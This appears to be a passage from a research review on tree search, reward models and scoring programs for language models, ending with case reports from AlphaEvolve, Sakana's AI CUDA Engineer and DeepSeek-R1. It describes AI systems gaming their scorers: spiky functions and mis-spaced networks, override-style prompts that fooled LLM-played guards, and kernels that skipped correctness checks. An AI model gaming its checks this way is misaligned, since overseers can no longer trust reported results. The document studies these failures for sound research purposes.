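(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of their pairwise similarities)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed from the verifier's internal representation of each partial solution. The sum includes each pair in both orders and each candidate's similarity to itself, which is 1. A larger B makes the search rely less on the scores, and B = 0 gives ordinary beam search.

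Suppose the search may keep two of three candidates, whose invented scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each. With B = 0.5, the first two have a combined value of 1.78 − 0.5 × √3.9 = 0.79, while the first and third have a combined value of 1.70 − 0.5 × √2.2 = 0.96. The search therefore keeps the first and third, which leaves it an alternative if the verifier has overrated the approach that the first two share.

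This rule requires no retraining. It improved process-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods tested in 14 of 16 settings.

Yu and colleagues tried a cruder method, drawing the surviving paths at random with better odds for higher scores. At their highest temperature, the draw was close to uniform, yet it kept at least one valid path more often than choosing the verifier's top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the unseen levels. This reflects poorly on the verifier, although the measure favors variety because one valid path out of eight is enough. The researchers measured only this selection step, not whether complete searches solved more problems.

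They also tested a form of lookahead, in which the base model finishes each partial solution once and the same verifier scores the result. Using only this score improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. So the verifier was more useful for scoring finished solutions than the partial ones it was trained to score.

### When the user needs one answer

The solved fraction counts a problem as solved by sampling if any of the 32 solutions is correct, even if nobody identifies which one. This is the right measure for a formal proof or a program with good tests, because a checker can find the correct solution. But most users want a single answer, and a verifier that misjudges openings may also pick the wrong finished solution. The deficits that Yu and colleagues report could therefore shrink or disappear if the verifier had to pick one of the sampled solutions.

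*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the single answers that different methods gave on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the process reward model released with it scored them. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
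| Best-of-8, by the score at the last step | **72.7%** |
| Beam search, four paths kept | 71.9% |
| Most common answer among eight | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight samples correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8, but they generated considerably more tokens. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at the first finished solution, did far worse. The last row gives the fraction of problems for which sampling produced a correct solution, which is seven points higher than the fraction for which the scorer selected one. Sampling therefore loses a good part of its advantage in the final selection, but not enough for tree search to do better.

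The scores were least reliable earlier in a solution, where tree search depends on them most. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on types of problems that were not in the reward model's training data. The Monte Carlo search had the best average rank among the tree methods, and Cinquin and colleagues think this is because it used only the scores of finished solutions.

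Some comparisons favor tree search over best-of-N. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo tree search performed best as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. It recommends Monte Carlo tree search when computation is plentiful. These papers use different scorers, models and ways of counting the budget, and any of these differences could reverse a gap of a few points.

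An experiment in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) isolates the effect of the scorer by running the same beam search on the same model with two different scorers. One ranked prefixes by perplexity, which measures how well the base model predicts its own text. The other was a process reward model. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the beam grew from one path to four.

| Base model | Perplexity | Process reward model |
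|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Mistral was the weakest of the three models and gained the most from the better scorer, rising from 42.3% to 51.2%. However, a beam of four is narrow, and Yu and colleagues also found that search did well with few paths but ran into problems as the number of paths grew.

The way a scorer is trained also affects search results. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), beam search kept four paths and tried four, eight or 12 extensions of each. A scorer trained only on final answers remained competitive, while one trained on automatically generated step labels did substantially worse, and its results varied more with the number of extensions. The paper's method, which combines both kinds of evidence, beat the answer-only scorer by 4.9 points at 12 extensions. Together with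 the problems with Math-Shepherd's labels, these results suggest that training on bad step labels can produce a worse scorer than using no step labels.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tried to find how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to outperform re-ranking complete programs (best-of-N). They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short Python programs for mathematics problems, and built an artificial scorer that had access to the correct answer but inverted its score at a chosen rate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to outperform it.

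The requirement is so strict because the search rated each new step by finishing the program several times and taking the highest score, so a single wrong score can make a bad step look good. Suppose it finishes a bad step five times and all five programs are worthless. If the scorer inverts 20% of its scores, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five looks excellent. At 10%, the chance is still 41%. Tree search runs this risk at every step, rather than once as in re-ranking.

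In Chen and colleagues' tests, tree search with real scorers did not significantly improve on re-ranking. On Spider, a set of database questions, the best real scorer reached 70.3% accuracy with re-ranking and 67.5% with tree search. A perfect scorer would have reached 71.0% with re-ranking and 76.2% with tree search. The search often committed to a wrong partial program that had a high score and hardly explored anything else. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On Bird, a harder set, one scorer took 17 seconds per question with re-ranking and 385 with tree search.

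Tied scores caused errors even with a perfect scorer. The researchers examined 25 Bird questions that tree search got wrong but a simpler method, repeatedly revising a complete program, got right. In 12 of them, tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores, often early in the search, when all of them still scored zero. A feedback function that gives partial credit would reduce this problem.

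The most useful finding for someone writing a feedback function is that simple changes improved the scorers. In half of 50 pairs that CodeLlama-13B misjudged, it had preferred a query that would not run. Chen and colleagues gave such queries a score of zero and showed the model the results of running the others. Its accuracy on Spider pairs rose from 58.2% to 83.6%.

These scorers are old. GPT-4-Turbo already ranked 93.8% of the mathematics pairs correctly in 2024, and current models should exceed 90% on many such tasks. But this accuracy is for finished programs, and in a preliminary test language models were poor at judging unfinished ones, so the search had to complete every program before scoring it.

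### Difficulty and budget

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how to spend a fixed amount of computation on each question. They sorted MATH questions into five groups by how often their base model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, solved them. They chose the best method for each group using half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Choosing by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as about a quarter of the computation. No method gained much on the hardest questions, where a larger model worked better.

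The saving is partly theoretical because the budget leaves out the 2,048 samples per question that the researchers drew to estimate difficulty. Someone with a single prompt would use many times the budget on those samples before starting to answer it. The estimate makes more sense for a company that handles thousands of similar requests.

Snell and colleagues also had to replace their first scorer, a process reward model trained on a public dataset of human step labels, because even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes. They suspect a mismatch, since GPT-4 had written the solutions in the dataset and PaLM 2 wrote the ones the scorer had to judge. They trained a new scorer on completions sampled from their own base model. A user who pairs a downloaded scorer with a different base model risks the same mismatch.

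Later work also found that the best method varies. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that it depends heavily on the base model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With the method tuned to all three, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was best everywhere. For a given type of model, the results from the best available strategy improved steadily with more computation. Search could still get worse as it grows, because the best strategy at a large budget may differ from the best at a small one.

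### Capping the reward on each token

The mathematics experiments could measure true quality directly because the problems have right answers. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tests ARGS on open-ended chat. ARGS adds a weighted reward to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF at four reward weights from 0.5 to 2. On 300 of the prompts, GPT-4 compared these answers with Qwen3-8B's unguided answers.

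At a weight of 0.5, the guidance did no visible harm. As the weight increased, the average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 came to prefer the unguided answer more than 60% of the time. Khanov and colleagues had seen the reward itself fall at large weights, which at least gives a warning. There was no such warning in this experiment because the reward kept rising as the answers got worse by GPT-4's ratings.

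The researchers then capped the reward any one token could earn. An invented example with a weight of 1.5 shows how the cap works.

| Next token | Log-probability | Reward | Total | Total with rewards capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | **1.75** |
| B | −6.0 | 6.0 | **3.00** | −3.00 |

The base model gives B a probability of about 0.25%, but without a cap, B still wins because of its large reward. If rewards are capped at 2 and none is negative, they can offset a log-probability difference of at most 3, so a token can overtake another only if the base model gives it at least about a twentieth of the other's probability.

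With a cap of 2, GPT-4's ratings did not collapse at any weight tested. At the larger weights, a cap of 5 also gave better ratings than no cap. Both caps lowered the average reward, so choosing a setting by reward would have ruled them out despite their better ratings.

A cap also erases differences between good candidates, because everything above it gets the same score. On questions from Reddit, capping barely changed the average reward with ARGS (3.29, against 3.26 without a cap). With controlled decoding, which relies on a trained value function, capping lowered the reward from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as with no guidance. The paper mainly proposes a smoother limit, an S-shaped curve that flattens for very high and very low rewards, with its midpoint set separately for each prompt. This raised the average reward to 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding. GPT-4 rated the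 resulting answers better than or tied with those from the unmodified methods in about two-thirds of comparisons.

### Where search pays

Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that tree search works best when something can reliably check the finished answer, as in mathematics and programming. They say Monte Carlo methods routinely gain 10–40% over greedy decoding in those areas. They expect only marginal improvements over strong alternatives for open-ended text that can't be checked for correctness. For short or easy problems, or when scores are only weakly related to correctness, they advise re-ranking or a vote among a few samples instead of tree search.

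The two halves of this judgment use different baselines. Greedy decoding writes one answer, so a gain over it does not show that tree search is better than best-of-N with the same computation. Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search with a learned scorer had no gain over best-of-N in mathematics. Whether tree search helps seems to depend less on the subject than on whether the search can use an actual check. Grade-school mathematics problems have exact answers, but a user asking the question doesn't have them, and a process reward model only estimates correctness.

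On open-ended text, TreeBoN won roughly 55% to 65% of comparisons with best-of-N. At 60%, best-of-N still gives the preferred answer two times in five, and GPT-4 was the only judge. It is hard to say how much a different judge would matter, but reward models can disagree a great deal about which answer is best. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, UltraRM ranked the same response first out of ten as one Skywork model on 19.7% of prompts, and as another on 35.7%. Random choice would give 10%. The best response a search finds using one reward model may therefore rank several places lower under another, so users who care about their own standard would need to read some of the results themselves.

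## Reports from systems built on search and scoring

Tree search works best when it can actually test a finished answer. Some companies have built large systems around such tests, and their reports describe searches that ran for hours or days, with a program scoring the answers.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system of that name that searches for computer programs. The user supplies three things, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, explain: a description of the problem, a scoring program, and a seed program that already solves the problem, however badly. The system then repeats a cycle:

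1. It takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Two Gemini language models propose changes. The faster model supplies many ideas, and the stronger one supplies more considered suggestions.
3. The user's scoring program runs each new program and scores it.
4. Programs that score well go into the database and can become starting points for later ones.

Each node is a complete draft, and the system is designed to avoid filling the database with near-copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes selection methods that balance a program's score against variety in traits such as length and complexity.

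The kissing problem shows what a user has to write. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, fixed the number of spheres, gave each a radius of 1 and placed them all against the central one. Two spheres overlap if the distance d between their centers is less than 2, so the scoring program added up the overlaps:

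loss = Σ max(0, 2 − d) over all pairs of spheres

A loss of zero means a valid arrangement. Two centers 1.9 apart add 0.1 to the loss, and moving them to 1.95 apart halves that, so the loss reflects partial progress. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found room for 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Because computers round numbers, the loss is often tiny instead of exactly zero. The mathematicians accepted a loss below about 10⁻²⁰, since they could then prove that an exact arrangement exists.

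A similar smooth score helped Georgiev and colleagues with a puzzle about cylinders that must all touch each other. Scoring the distances between the cylinders gave better results than counting how many touched. The loss fell to about 10⁻²³ within two hours for seven cylinders, but never got below 0.003 for eight, which suggests that no such arrangement of eight exists.

In most of these experiments, the programs in the database were search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials, so the scoring program evaluated far more candidates than the language model wrote.

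The team tried 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Advice in the prompt made a large difference. In one problem the goal was a long sequence of +1s and −1s that stays balanced in a particular sense. With the same scoring rule, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 without help and 380 after a hint about the structure to try. The best possible length is 1,160. Putting guidance in the prompt as well as the score helped, as it did with DeAL's ten-word summaries.

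Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, which seems to be the easy end of the range. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

Users don't necessarily need Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

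### Loopholes in the mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. It happened on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function with a large value of a certain integral. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scoring program estimated the integral numerically. For example, a program that estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 points will overestimate the area if the curve has a narrow spike at each of those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate wrong and received an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which worked well on related problems.

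In a second case, they did carry out a repair. The problem was to find how few triangles a very large network of points joined by edges can have for a given density of edges. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks. The scoring program plotted each network's triangle density against its edge density, joined the dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area earned a better score.

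The mistake was joining the points with straight lines, which can fall below the true minimum. A network with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of them can have a triangle density as low as 0.222. A line between those two points passes through 0.133 at an edge density of 0.6, but the true minimum there is about 0.142, so the scoring gave credit for networks that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks to exploit this and scored better than the proven optimum, which is how the mathematicians noticed the mistake.

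They replaced the straight lines with two facts about the true curve: it never falls as edges are added, and its slope never exceeds 3. In the example, the first fact means the minimum at 0.6 is at most 0.222, and the second means it is at most 0.3. The new program uses the lower figure, which is a worse estimate than 0.133 but can't be below the true minimum. The search could now reduce the area only by finding better networks, and it converged to the correct curve.

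Other problems needed smaller safeguards.

| Problem | Possible loophole | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Touching cylinders | Nearly parallel cylinders that "touch" only through rounding errors | Require them to touch inside a cube of side 100 |
| Polygon with many equal distances | Corners pushed almost on top of each other | Fix the polygon's width and penalise very short sides |
| Last sign change of a function | Errors in fast, approximate arithmetic | A slower check with exact fractions |

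A scoring program can also be correct but too narrow. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about tiling an n × n grid, the prompt required a method that works for every n, but the scoring program tested only perfect squares such as 16 and 25. The search followed the score, so AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square but produced inconsistent results on other grids.

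Sometimes a score is surprising because the human analysis was wrong, rather than because the system found a loophole. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve couldn't reach the score the mathematicians expected. They looked at its best attempts and realised their analysis had overlooked a condition. They then conjectured corrected inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, has since proved.

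### Language models inside the scoring program

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which the score depended on a cheap language model. In the first, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identifies a hidden mathematical function by questioning a model that had been given the function. The model was told not to reveal it, but some questions led the model to include the formula in its answer, and the best programs got better at asking those questions. The team then allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers and counted anything else as "yes". This kept the formula out of the model's answers, but the model still gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

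The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions to find the door with $110 behind it. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow the rules. The strategy scored only $83 because the models made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you…, would you say yes?" The search continued to rewrite the questions.

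| Approach | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Correct strategy, original wording | $83 |
| Same logic, clearer wording | $94 |
| Tells the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one | $98 |
| Claims that a system error requires truthful answers | $103 |
| Claims that an override has suspended the guard's personality | $110 |

The table shows a very clear case of over-optimisation. The last program has a perfect score but no longer solves the puzzle, because a guard who really always lied would ignore the override and lie. The worst score in the table belongs to the first program, which does solve the puzzle.

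### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups, and that the company conceded its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let some kernels avoid the check that their output was correct.

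Without that check, the score rewards only speed, and the fastest kernel is one that does no work. If a working kernel takes 10 milliseconds and an empty one takes 0.1, the empty one appears 100 times faster. A kernel can get around the check if, for example, a test leaves the correct answer in memory where the kernel can read it. The company warned that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox", and acknowledged that the system might still be cheating.

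Clark (2025) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 401* that the exploit was discovered after a Twitter user examined some of the kernels. The mathematicians could recognize a false score more easily, because a score better than a proven optimum has to be wrong. The developers were hoping to find a very fast kernel, so a high score gave them less reason for suspicion. It is sensible to test the winning program again on new inputs, with separate code that the search has never run against.

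### DeepSeek-R1 and tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek considered learned scores and tree search for its reasoning model but used neither for the reasoning itself. The scores were for training, not for search on a single prompt. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the two early attempts that DeepSeek's researchers describe as failures.

The first was a process reward model. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a learned score of this kind "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it complicates the whole process. The second was Monte Carlo tree search over tokens. They found it hard to train a value model that was fine-grained enough, so the language model could not keep improving through its own searches.

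What they used instead was simple. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a rule-based program checked the final answer to each mathematics problem, or ran code against test cases, and a second rule checked the format. For each question the model wrote 16 complete answers. The training method, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

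If four of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer is worth one point, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't require scoring prefixes, so it avoids the difficulty that made the tree search fail.

During this training, accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers, which is a kind of search that uses a vote instead of a scorer, raised it to 86.7%.

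DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that a learned value model is hard to train well enough for repeated self-improvement. It is weaker evidence about tree search on a single prompt, where the score only has to stay accurate through one search. It also doesn't rule out tree search in training if the rewards come from a reliable check. *DeepSearch* (2025) combines Monte Carlo tree search with checks of finished answers to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and reports gains as parts of the method are added. It chooses the next node to extend from anywhere in the tree, instead of descending from the root each time.

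In its experiments, training on the mistake the model was most confident about worked best. Averaged across six sets of mathematics problems, this scored 0.86 points higher than training on a random mistake and 1.05 points higher than training on the least confident one. The differences are small and the model is tiny by current standards, but a search tree offers many mistakes to choose from.

### Repairing a score

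Both kinds of scoring had loopholes in these reports, but they differed mostly in what the developers could do about them. Once the mathematicians understood the triangle problem, they could identify the faulty line-drawing rule, replace it and prove that the new rule was safe, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model.

DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had judged. To reduce bias towards whichever response came first, the team had each pair judged four times, with the order shuffled. To keep the reward model from learning to favor length, they kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length overall. These measures are sensible, but they work through the data, and only new tests can show whether they succeeded. Even with these measures, the team used preference rewards only in the last 400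 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because more steps might lead to reward hacking.

However, an error in a program is easier to fix than to find. Anyone on the Sakana AI team could read its evaluation code, but they still missed the hole before the announcement. In the triangle problem, too, reading the code beforehand was not enough, and the mathematicians found the error by looking at a suspicious result. In practice, a user has to inspect the top-scoring outputs whether the score comes from a program or a reward model, but an error in a program is easier to correct once found.

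Hand-written scoring also suits fewer tasks. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three problems, lists the work left to the mathematician: designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics", interpreting the constructions and proving the theorems. Nobody knows how to write a program that scores helpfulness, so DeepSeek kept a reward model for general prompts. It also added one simple rule-based score, the share of words in the intended language, because its language model had been mixing English and Chinese. This made the language model slightly less accurate but its output easier to read, and the developers could see that trade-off and choose whether to accept it.

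### How often scoring fails

Each of these cases shows how a failure can happen, but none gives a failure rate. Georgiev and colleagues come closest to a fair sample because they report every problem they tried, including brief and failed attempts, but they don't count how many of their scoring programs had loopholes.

Commercial reports are more selective. Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) collects what it calls the system's most significant results. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over an already optimised solution, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Route efficiency and training speed are useful examples of objectives that a business can measure. But a list of successes doesn't show how many projects failed or how often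 a high score turned out to be false.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal. Most such tasks use a hand-written program to decide whether the agent succeeded. Given only the task description, frontier models could exploit 323 of the tasks, or 16%. This figure measures how many tasks a capable model can cheat on, not how often a model will cheat in ordinary use. For search, the number of exploitable tasks may be more relevant, because a long search makes many attempts and keeps whatever scores best.

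The researchers automate the repair with a loop that alternates between attacking a scoring program and fixing it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the agents' behavior. It covers thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly improve GPU kernels and other algorithms, and evaluates the results on tasks hidden from the agents. An agent that improves its visible score without improving on the hidden tasks has found a loophole, or at least a change that works only on the visible tasks.
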